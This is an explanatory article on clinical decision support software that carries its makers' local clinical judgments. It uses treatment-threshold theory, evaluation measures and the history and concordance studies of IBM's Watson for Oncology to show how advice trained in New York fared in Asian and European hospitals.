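# Clinical decision support trained on one institution's norms and deployed elsewhere

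## How clinical decision support takes on its makers' judgments

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk score or an alert about a particular patient. It usually runs inside a hospital's electronic health record and uses data staff have already entered, such as age, diagnoses, blood results and current drugs. Some programs do little more than warn that two drugs interact. Others are statistical models fitted to many thousands of past admissions. In recent years, doctors have also begun to consult language models, which give advice in ordinary prose.

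The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates part of this software as medical devices, describes both a treatment adviser and a risk score in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The treatment adviser recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The other program predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the doctor still has to decide what to do about that risk.

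Most such tools come from a particular group, such as one cancer hospital, a vendor's partner hospitals or the doctors of one country. Many users work elsewhere, where the patients, available drugs and clinical habits are different. They also have their own standard of care, meaning what colleagues would expect a competent clinician in that place and time to do for a patient. A tool that follows a different standard can give them advice that is harmful or merely unfamiliar, and it is often hard to tell which.

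### Three routes into a tool

Clinical decision support takes on its makers' judgments most directly when an institution's experts write the recommendations. A panel decides what to do in each situation that comes up in its field, and programmers turn the decisions into software. Hospitals have long made order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and drugs for a given condition) this way, and the FDA guidance explicitly refers to tailoring them to "clinician preference". Specialists at a single New York hospital provided much of the training for Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for advising on cancer treatment.

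Judgments also enter through past records, which supply the labels. A label is the answer that developers train a model to reproduce, such as "this patient had sepsis" or "give this drug", and some labels depend on judgment more than others. A pathologist determines from tissue whether an ovarian tumor was malignant, and pathologists in two countries would mostly agree. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single confirming test, so the label depends on which definition the developer picked and what the staff wrote down. If the developer counts a patient as septic once a doctor has ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, the model learns in part when doctors at that hospital start to worry. The label "give this drug" records only the doctor's choice.

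Even a short formula reflects its makers' judgments. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function calculated from a blood test, to set drug doses and to decide who qualifies for a transplant. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe the choices behind it. Most of the original study groups consisted of Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well the equation would work for others. Its developers chose to make the estimate match directly measured filtration as closely as possible. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for whether the patient was Black, which made it more accurate by that measure. From 2020, major hospitals challenged the adjustment, partly because it could delay a patient's eligibility for a transplant. The dispute was more about what the formula should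 achieve than about how kidneys work. A national task force then recommended an equation without race.

The last route is grading, which matters most for language models. Once a model has learned to predict text, contractors write sample answers for it to imitate. Raters then rank several answers to the same question, and the developer fits a second model to the rankings and uses its scores as the reward in further training. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. Raters need not be clinicians, though for a medical product they often are.

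Grading schemes for tests can have a similar effect indirectly, since developers tend to keep the versions that score well. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The chatbot lost marks on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish on the US market and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

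### Why good doctors treat similar patients differently

This matters mainly because competent doctors don't all treat similar patients the same way. Such differences between doctors, hospitals or countries are called practice variation. Some of it comes from error or inertia, but a good part has legitimate causes.

Evidence is often too limited to settle a clinical question, and guideline panels that read the same studies make different judgments. Osteoporosis is common and well studied, yet Bui and colleagues point out that the US guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about 10 variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables. They attribute such differences to social and economic circumstances and guideline writers' preferences, as well as to the science.

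Available drugs and budgets also differ between hospitals. Advice to give a medicine that the hospital does not stock, or that no insurer will pay for, is useless, and the sensible second choice can look like a mistake to someone who compares it with a foreign guideline. Where specialists are scarce, doctors have reason to refer less readily, because every unnecessary referral delays a patient who needs one. Patients differ as well, so a cough that has lasted three weeks is much stronger evidence of tuberculosis in some countries than in others.

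Preferences also affect these judgments. Yu and colleagues describe a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose parents might ask for growth hormone. His hormone level peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. The cutoff for a normal result is 10 in the US and 7 in many other countries, so his result is low in the US but normal in those countries. The cutoff explains only part of the disagreement. A specialist may weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against a height gain that could be zero, while the boy may think a possible two centimeters is well worth it, and the insurer may have a third view. According to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, physicians tend to value health outcomes differently from patients, whose views "ultimately matter more".

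### What is the case, and what to do about it

A tool may estimate something about a patient (does this patient have sepsis?) or recommend an action (start antibiotics now). An estimate is more likely to hold elsewhere, because bodies work in much the same way everywhere. It can still be wrong in a new hospital if the laboratory measures things differently, if staff record less, or if the training labels reflected local habits. A recommendation depends on the estimate and also on what is at stake, which is partly local.

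Decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has an exact way to put this. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published the idea of a treatment threshold in 1975. Suppose that a patient has a disease with probability p and that no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating a person who does not. On average, treatment then gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the loss when

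p > H / (H + B).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). Benefit and harm can be measured in deaths, years of life or money, as long as both use the same unit.

In a hospital where H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. In a second hospital the benefit is the same, but treating a healthy person does three times the harm, perhaps because the only available drug is more toxic or because nobody can monitor the patient afterwards. H is then 3, and the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. For a patient with a 15% probability of disease, the expected benefit of treatment in the first hospital is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and the expected harm is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the doctor should treat. In the second hospital the expected benefit is still 1.35,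 but the expected harm is 0.85 × 3 = 2.55, so the doctor should not treat. Both doctors are right, even though they decide differently and agree on the probability of disease.

Pauker and Kassirer later extended the idea to diagnostic tests. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further tests. A test is worth doing only between the two. Information is therefore useful only when it could change the decision. A text by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the example of an exercise test after which the probability of disease would be 98% if the result was abnormal and 76% if it was normal. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 50% would treat either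 way. A risk score is also useful only when it could change the decision, so it may be worth having in one hospital but not in another.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the formula's thresholds have often looked implausibly far from those doctors use, which has kept it out of everyday practice. The formula also fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the event then counts twice. The original version did not explicitly include the patient's own values. In the revision by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has a threshold twice as high.

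Doctors' thresholds differ. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 US and Swiss clinicians written cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease, and asked for each case whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or treat. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, the Americans wanted a probability of 76% before treating and the Swiss 58%. For influenza, the Americans began testing at 4.5% and the Swiss at 32%, so neither group was consistently more cautious. These are answers to a web survey, and the same doctors may act differently on a busy ward.

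Data on real referrals point the same way. In *Distinguishing variation in referral accuracy from referral threshold*, Burton, McLernon and Lee (2017) examined five years of urgent referrals for suspected cancer from 5,479 general practices in England. They tested whether practices differed in accuracy (how well they picked out patients with cancer) or in threshold (how much suspicion they required before referring). Both varied, but 36.8% of practices stood out for their threshold and 22% for their accuracy. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to assume how many patients with worrying symptoms did not have cancer. The age of a practice's patients, their cancer rate and local deprivation were modestly associated with accuracy but not with threshold. Burton and colleagues also estimated that if every practice referred as readily as the top fifth, the urgent route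 would find 3.3% more cancers but require 36.9% more urgent referrals. Data on cancer alone cannot determine whether finding those cancers justifies the extra referrals.

A bare risk score leaves this trade-off to the hospital. An alert, such as the sepsis warnings now common in US hospitals, already includes a cutoff that somebody chose. A program that recommends a treatment gives only the final choice, so a doctor who disagrees cannot easily tell whether the disagreement is about the patient's condition or about what matters.

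Language models blur the two further, and their advice shifts with the wording of the request. Yu and colleagues put the growth hormone case to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and told it to answer as the treating doctor, as the insurance company and as the boy's parents. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor and co-author of the paper, has used similar demonstrations in teaching. In the case described in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), the advice changed with the frame of reference, although the patient and the facts stayed the same. One proposed remedy is a label that discloses the values in a model's recommendations, but there were no measurements to put on such a label when Basu (2026) took up the idea in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*.

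### How researchers score a tool

Studies of these tools repeatedly use five measures, which can be illustrated with real counts from a model called ADNEX. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between extensive and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports ADNEX's results for 894 women when a predicted risk of 10% or more counted as high.

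| | Malignant tumor | Benign tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk (under 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, which is 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, which is 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is 414 of 578, or 72%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Almost half of these women had cancer. In a clinic where one woman in ten had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 23%.

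The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cutoff, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates later observed. ADNEX did less well on this measure, since its predictions added up to about 353 cancers but 434 women had one. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the cutoff for cancer surgery.

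Where the test patients come from matters as much as the measure. External validation is a test on patients from an institution that supplied no training data, although Van Calster and colleagues also count a test on patients from a later period. Local validation is a test on patients at the hospital that will use the tool. If the tool performs poorly there, the hospital can try local retraining, which means refitting all or part of the model on its own records. The mildest form only rescales the predicted risks, which can repair calibration but cannot improve the AUROC because the patients stay ranked in the same order.

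Retraining does not supply the threshold either. The 10% cutoff for ADNEX reflects a judgment that the benefit of extensive surgery for a woman with cancer is 9 times the harm of the same surgery for a woman without it. Clinicians from several countries proposed cutoffs from 5% to 40%. Compared with operating extensively on everyone, the 10% cutoff spares 296 women needless surgery and misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts 9 times as much as each needless surgery, the gain is 296 and the loss is 180, so the tool is worth using. At a hospital whose doctors prefer a 5% cutoff, each missed cancer counts 19 times as much, and the loss rises to 380. That hospital could still do well with ADNEX at its own cutoff, but if it adopted the 10% cutoff with the software, it would do worse than with no model.

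## Watson for Oncology and its training at one New York hospital

The New York hospital that trained Watson for Oncology was Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and IBM sold the software on five continents.

IBM built Watson to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat Ken Jennings, the game's most famous champion. As Lohr recounts in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021), IBM then looked for a business to build on it and settled on health care. David Ferrucci, who had led the quiz project, warned colleagues that the machine could spot word patterns and predict trivia answers but was not an all-purpose adviser. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting with something narrow, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, but IBM chose to start with cancer treatment.

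IBM signed its agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering in 2012 and was selling Watson for Oncology within a few years. In September 2017, the medical news site STAT published an investigation by Ross and Swetlitz (2017), *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which Scientific American reprinted. By then, only two US hospitals had adopted the product, and it sold better in India and Southeast Asia. Most customers therefore worked under a different standard of care from the doctors who trained the software. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

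### From patient details to colored options

A nurse or doctor first entered the patient's details. Watson could extract some of them from written notes, but a clinician had to check the result, and staff typed everything in at hospitals that had not linked the software to their records. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this before clicking a button marked "Ask Watson".

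The details had to fit a list of attributes that experts considered relevant to treatment. The breast cancer list had 270, including the tumor's characteristics, earlier treatments, other illnesses and how well the major organs worked, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study that IBM paid for and helped to write. A single case needed far fewer attributes; for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, the software required 13, according to *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018).

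The software then drew on training cases, each labeled with the treatment that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had chosen. Suwanvecho and colleagues call these cases the system's "source of ground truth". IBM did not publish exactly how the software used them to recommend treatment for a new patient, which is why Keikes and colleagues call the software a black box.

The software returned a ranked list of treatments in three color-coded groups. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a Chinese lung cancer study, describes them. Green treatments were "recommended" and had a strong base of evidence. Amber treatments were "for consideration", as suitable alternatives if the oncologist agreed. Red treatments were "not recommended" because of a specific contraindication or strong evidence against them. The software returned no recommendation for cases it didn't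 cover.

Watson was famous for its ability to search text, which it had used in the quiz to find answers in digitized reference works. In oncology, as Ross and Swetlitz explain, its training by doctors determined the recommendation, and the search only added supporting literature. For each treatment, Watson searched a large store of journals, textbooks and guidelines for articles that matched the patient and showed them to the doctor.

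The software's recommendations did not always match the studies it cited. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, told the reporters that for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the software sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally used only after such spread. The study it cited in support was about patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could not find out why the software had recommended the drug, because the recommendation was not based on that study.

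Accounts differ on how much published guidelines contributed. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review by Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), describes a system with limited machine learning and a knowledge base drawn mainly from Memorial Sloan Kettering's expertise and the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a widely used US reference. Ross and Swetlitz attribute the recommendations entirely to the hospital's training. The standard was American in both accounts, and they may differ less than they appear to, since the hospital's oncologists presumably follow the US guidelines much of the time.

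### How specialists assigned a color without a trial

Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a training session about bladder cancer on Manhattan's Upper East Side. Five IBM engineers met with three of the hospital's oncologists, one each for surgery, radiation and drug treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, headed the medical side.

Within minutes, the doctors training Watson came to patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that this seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence." No randomized trial could settle the matter, but the doctors had to give the software an answer,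 so they continued through one scenario after another. Good evidence supported some of their answers, but many fell into a gray area or depended on what the patient would want.

A color assigned in this way depends partly on values, because patients will disagree about whether a small chance of a cure is worth the serious harm of losing a bladder. An oncologist in another country who saw the option in green could not even tell that the New York doctors had no trial to guide them.

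The training also left out how patients fared after treatment, including how long they lived. Later sessions would go over cases from the hospital, but only to reinforce which treatments its doctors preferred. If the doctors were wrong about a treatment, nothing in the training would correct the error. In The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, compared the process to training a young doctor. The comparison is fair, except that a young doctor who moves abroad keeps learning from new colleagues.

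### The dispute over bias

Seidman agreed that the hospital's views shaped the advice and defended that influence. "We are not at all hesitant about inserting our bias," Seidman told Ross and Swetlitz, calling it "a very unapologetic bias". The hospital followed the evidence where there was any. Seidman argued that the next best thing was the experience of doctors who had treated thousands of patients, and that a doctor who rarely saw a given cancer should be able to use it. This argument is strong when applied to a hospital without specialists, such as one in Mongolia that had no oncologist and followed the software almost every time, but weaker in a city whose specialists have long experience with their own patients.

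Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's Watson Health division, denied that the hospital's role created any bias: "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." That could not be true of Watson for Oncology as IBM had built it, because most of the data was in the literature store, and adding another million articles would not change an option's rating from amber to green. IBM later said that DiSanzo had meant Watson in general.

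Some customers had the same misunderstanding. A doctor at Jupiter told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group thought the database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

Leif Jensen, who ran the center at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen that includes the oncology department, complained that Watson for Oncology put too much weight on American studies and too little on European and international ones. The hospital dropped the project after its doctors agreed with only about a third of the recommendations. Martijn van Oijen, an epidemiologist at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam who strongly favors AI in cancer care, said that Memorial Sloan Kettering had excellent specialists but no monopoly on expertise, and that some hospitals elsewhere took a different approach.

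Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it also supplied international journals, including the *Lancet* and the *BMJ*. This answers only part of the objection, because an article could be in the software's library without affecting the recommendation. IBM's more relevant reply was that hospitals could adapt the software to local practice, drugs and budgets, as one in Bangkok did.

Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, was worried about which patients' cases were used to train Watson. Memorial Sloan Kettering treats a generally affluent population, so the cases did not reflect the economic and social problems of patients in poorer countries. Ossorio predicted, without measuring it, that the software would learn "race, gender, and class bias" and make that bias harder to notice. Her prediction is most plausible for class bias, since a doctor whose patients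 can usually get an expensive drug has little reason to record what to do when they can't.

Ossorio also thought that IBM should have had to prove the product safe and effective before selling it. Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor who had just left his job as deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health, replied that nobody had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. Unlike the benefit of a parachute, though, the right choice between two chemotherapies is often not obvious.

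### The internal documents

Norden had been much more critical inside the company. In June and July 2017 he gave two presentations on the product's problems, and the slides circulated widely among Watson Health's managers. STAT's reporters saw parts of them and described them in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

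Norden put much of the blame on the training. The cases were "synthetic", with patients made up by the hospital's doctors, and one or two doctors gave the recommendations for each type of cancer. The slides listed eight cancers, with case counts ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many were enough. That February, however, IBM's website had mentioned "thousands of historical cases". Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, told STAT that buyers were led to expect the consensus of the whole hospital but got the consensus of only a small subset.

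If each of the 13 details needed for a colon cancer case could take only two values, there would be 8,192 possible combinations. Many of the differences would not affect treatment, so a few hundred well-chosen cases could still cover most of those that would. But they could also easily miss a rare combination that makes a standard drug dangerous.

Norden's example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The software recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab. Bevacizumab carries the strongest type of US warning because it can cause severe or fatal bleeding, and doctors are not supposed to give it to a patient who is already bleeding seriously.

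The slides also criticized IBM's concordance studies, which measured how often the advice matched the doctors' choice, for a design that made "negative findings unlikely". Norden thought IBM needed a rigorous study to convince sophisticated customers, but warned that running one while the product was already on sale could be "embarrassing at best".

Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab recommendation had come up in IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received it. The documents did not mention any harm to patients. Testing is meant to find such mistakes, but the product was still a concern because customers had also reported bad advice and IBM was already selling the software around the world.

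The hospital also defended the invented cases. It had started with records of real patients in 2014, but IBM decided that invented ones worked better. Old records reflect older standards of treatment and show only one treatment per patient, whereas an invented case can have several acceptable options. That argument is reasonable, and real records from the same hospital would also have reflected its habits. The weaker points were that only a small number of doctors invented the cases and that no one published a check of whether the invented patients resembled real ones.

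IBM told *Fortune* that the story was "not an accurate or timely representation", as Morris (2018) reported in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*. The company said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, and that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. The slides were a year old by then, so some of the faults may have been fixed. But the number of patients only measures use, so it doesn't show whether the advice was good.

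### Errors and differences of practice

The complaints about Watson involve two kinds of problem. Some advice would be wrong at any hospital, such as bevacizumab for a man who is bleeding severely. Other advice was reasonable in the US but unsuitable elsewhere. At a 2017 conference in South Korea, researchers reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Taiwan uses the same guidelines as the US, but doctors at one cancer center there often gave lower doses to limit side effects and expected to adjust the software's advice accordingly.

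To separate errors from differences between national guidelines, Keikes, van Oijen and colleagues compared the software's advice for 190 invented colon cancer patients with both Dutch and US guidelines. In 36% of cases, it recommended chemotherapy when the Dutch guideline did not, but it never recommended or suggested chemotherapy against the US guideline. The apparent high error rate in Amsterdam for this one decision was therefore largely due to differences between the countries' guidelines.

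That does not show that the software's advice was sound in general. Norden's slides included complaints that Memorial Sloan Kettering's recommendations also departed from the US guidelines and sometimes relied on an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Such a departure could be a mistake or the considered view of an expert who is ahead of the guideline, and a green label does not show which. One of Norden's proposed remedies would have helped here. IBM could use standard guidelines as the basis, customize them for each location, and mark where the hospital preferred its own approach. STAT could not establish whether IBM did any of this.

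### Updating and the end of the product

Even good advice went out of date quickly. Kris told Ross and Swetlitz that updating had been "a struggle". Shortly before, a single conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week. The trainers had to supply new cases as well as add the new paper to the literature store, because the recommendations depended on the cases. John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, was more optimistic, telling The ASCO Post that the time needed to learn a new cancer had fallen from six to nine months to about 30 days. By 2019, the hospital's oncologists were checking updates every one or two months.

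Treatment abroad also changes for local reasons, so faster updates from New York would not have solved the problem there. When South Korea's insurance system began to pay for biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells) for colorectal cancer, doctors there adopted them widely. Wu and colleagues report that early versions of Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy. The trainers would not have learned of the change from trial results or US guidelines.

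In August 2018, *The Wall Street Journal* found that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson cancer projects (Healthcare IT News, *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*). Kelly replied in IBM's *Watson Health* (2018) that such stories "distort and ignore facts". The following June, the software was quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals, according to Song (2019) in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis*.

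IBM discontinued a sister product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020, and Lohr reported in July 2021 that it had also shelved Watson for Oncology. Current and former IBM managers and scientists mostly blamed the company's early preference for big, difficult projects, so the poor fit abroad was probably just one of several causes. The analyst post *IBM Sells Watson Health* (Current Analysis, 2022) covered the sale of the whole health business the following February.

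## Watson's advice compared with doctors' decisions in Asia and Europe

Norden criticized IBM's concordance studies inside the company, but they were the main public evidence that Watson for Oncology worked. IBM advertised 96% agreement with doctors for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore and 83% overall at one in Bangkok, while a hospital in Copenhagen found about 33%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers counted agreement and which treatments each hospital could offer, so the rate alone is a poor guide to whether the advice was good.

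### How a concordance study works

Researchers usually start with patients whose treatment a tumor board has already chosen. A tumor board is a group of cancer specialists, such as surgeons, oncologists and radiologists, who choose treatments together. A doctor or nurse enters each patient's details into Watson and looks for the board's choice among the treatments Watson lists. A green treatment ("recommended") counts as agreement, and in most studies so does an amber one ("for consideration"). A red or unlisted treatment counts as disagreement.

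The agreement rate depends heavily on whether researchers count Watson's amber ("for consideration") options as agreement, and also on how they treat patients whom Watson does not cover. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, tested the software on stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China, and left out 63 patients it did not cover. They reported agreement in 128 of 235 cases, or 54.5%. If they had counted those 63 patients as disagreements, the rate would have been 43%.

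Studies also differ in which doctors' decisions they compare with the software's advice. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies of these systems in cancer care, 23 of them on Watson. Some compared the software with a tumor board, some with individual oncologists and some with the treatment the patient received. That last comparison can show a disagreement even when the doctor and the software recommended the same drug, because the patient may have refused it or been unable to pay. Doctors who have seen Watson's list may simply choose from it, so blinding matters too.

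### Results from individual hospitals

Four hospitals in India, South Korea and China produced results for both ways of counting.

| Hospital | Cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon | Colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Ruijin, Shanghai | Colorectal | 250 | 80.8% | 91% |
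| Qingdao University | Stomach | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |

Watson's rate of agreement with doctors at Manipal rose considerably before publication. The hospital's tumor board had 12 to 15 oncologists and met weekly, according to The ASCO Post. Watson at first agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions, which were about two years old, as IBM acknowledged. The board then reconsidered the cases of disagreement without seeing Watson's advice, and the rate rose to 90% in the early results and 93% in the published ones. A second look was reasonable because treatment had changed in the meantime. Because the board reconsidered only the disagreements, however, the review could raise the rate but not lower it.

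In *Journal Review*, the medical informatics professor Enrico Coiera (2018) listed further conditions behind the 93% agreement: the hospital's own staff had read the records and extracted the data in the form Watson needed, and the study left out some breast cancers. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy*, a Chinese study, mentions patients' other illnesses, preferences and social support in discussing the remaining disagreements.

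Both Korean studies in the table come from Gachon University Gil Medical Center. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found that 97.1% of the board's plans followed US guidelines. Most of Watson's did too, yet the board's choice was among Watson's green options for fewer than half of the patients. The guidelines often allow several drug combinations, and doctors in New York and Incheon ranked them differently.

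The stomach cancer study doesn't make clear whether the board chose treatments independently of Watson. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) states in one place that the board had recommended treatments before Watson analyzed the cases, and in another that the board made its final decision with reference to Watson's choice. If the second account is right, the 87.7% concordance partly reflects Watson's influence on the board.

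The Shanghai study has the strongest design of the five. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, enrolled patients as they came in, and neither the board nor the doctors running Watson knew what the other had advised. But the team also reviewed disagreements during the study and sent suggestions to Watson's maintainers, such as not recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. The maintainers adopted most of the suggestions, and agreement then rose in most treatment groups, so the 91% agreement partly reflects Watson's adjustment to this hospital.

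Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok first tested Watson on 211 patients with several cancers and found 83% agreement. A later round brought the total to 590 patients. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) report agreement of 81% for past cases and 80% for new ones, and say that regional guidelines often explained the differences.

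The Danish test was much smaller, and the hospital, Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, never published it. Aaro Tupasela and Ezio Di Nucci, two scholars who studied the trial, learned from interviews that the doctors had used 31 invented patients. The doctors fully agreed with Watson's advice for about a third, found it acceptable but not quite what they would do for another third, and considered it seriously flawed for the rest. The 33% counts only full agreement and is not far below the Korean rates for green options alone. Including partial agreement would raise it to about 67%. With only 31 cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 50%.

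The Danish doctors thought a third of Watson's advice was seriously flawed. They would have disregarded some of the US studies behind it entirely, and had more confidence in Nordic research because Nordic registries cover every cancer patient in the population.

### Why the doctors disagreed

In stomach cancer, many of the disagreements were about one drug, S-1. Doctors in Korea and China often prescribe this chemotherapy capsule, which is not routine in the US. For 38 of the 65 patients at Gachon Gil, the board's choice was not among Watson's green options. For 19 of those 38, the board had chosen S-1 alone after surgery, while Watson recommended either chemotherapy with radiation or a pair of other drugs. In Qingdao, 55 patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination Watson did not list. If it had, agreement there would have been 77.9% instead of 54.5%.

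Only 16 of the 107 disagreements in Qingdao involved a treatment that Watson rated red. The other 91 patients received treatments that were not on its lists, so the software had not advised against them. The 54.5% agreement rate therefore makes direct conflict between Watson and the doctors look more common than it was.

Surgery and radiation practices also differed. In Qingdao, 11 patients with advanced cancer had surgery after drug treatment, whereas Watson recommended drugs or radiation until the disease got worse. Another 11 had chemotherapy without the radiation that Watson would have added. Tian and colleagues explain that radiation is less accepted in China because of limited equipment and expertise, side effects and cost. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) reports that Chinese and US surgeons also operate on stomach cancer differently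 and follow different guidelines for treatment afterwards. Treatment after colon cancer surgery is more similar in the two countries, so Watson and Chinese doctors agree more often.

Watson sometimes recommended drugs that were not for sale locally. Wu and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which Watson agreed with the board for only 27.5% of 102 patients with metastatic breast cancer. In 40.5% of the disagreements, they differed because China had not yet approved CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs that stop cancer cells from dividing. Watson also did not offer icotinib and Endostar, two locally developed drugs that Chinese doctors use to treat lung cancer. Zhou and colleagues report that in one study of 149 patients, including both drugs would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

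Cost and insurance also led to treatment that differed from Watson's advice. Watson and the Korean board both recommended regorafenib for advanced rectal cancer, but some patients received older chemotherapy because the national insurance did not cover the drug. In China, patients with a type of breast cancer that responds to trastuzumab often had to start with chemotherapy instead because of the drug's price. Doctors in Mexico departed from Watson's advice because of cost and because the advice did not follow their national guidelines, according to *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, an IBM-funded review by Emani, Rui and colleagues. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (2018), a Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients, lists insurance among the main reasons for disagreement with Watson, along with the patient's age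 and Watson's failure to recommend two biologic drugs.

Other disagreements had nothing to do with local practice. A Chinese patient with lung cancer also had active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiation could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated it first. In another case, Watson ruled out a drug combination because of a poor kidney test result. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and used the combination when the result had improved. In Shanghai, Watson listed a drug for use after colon surgery that both Chinese and US guidelines had dropped for this purpose. A later version corrected the mistake.

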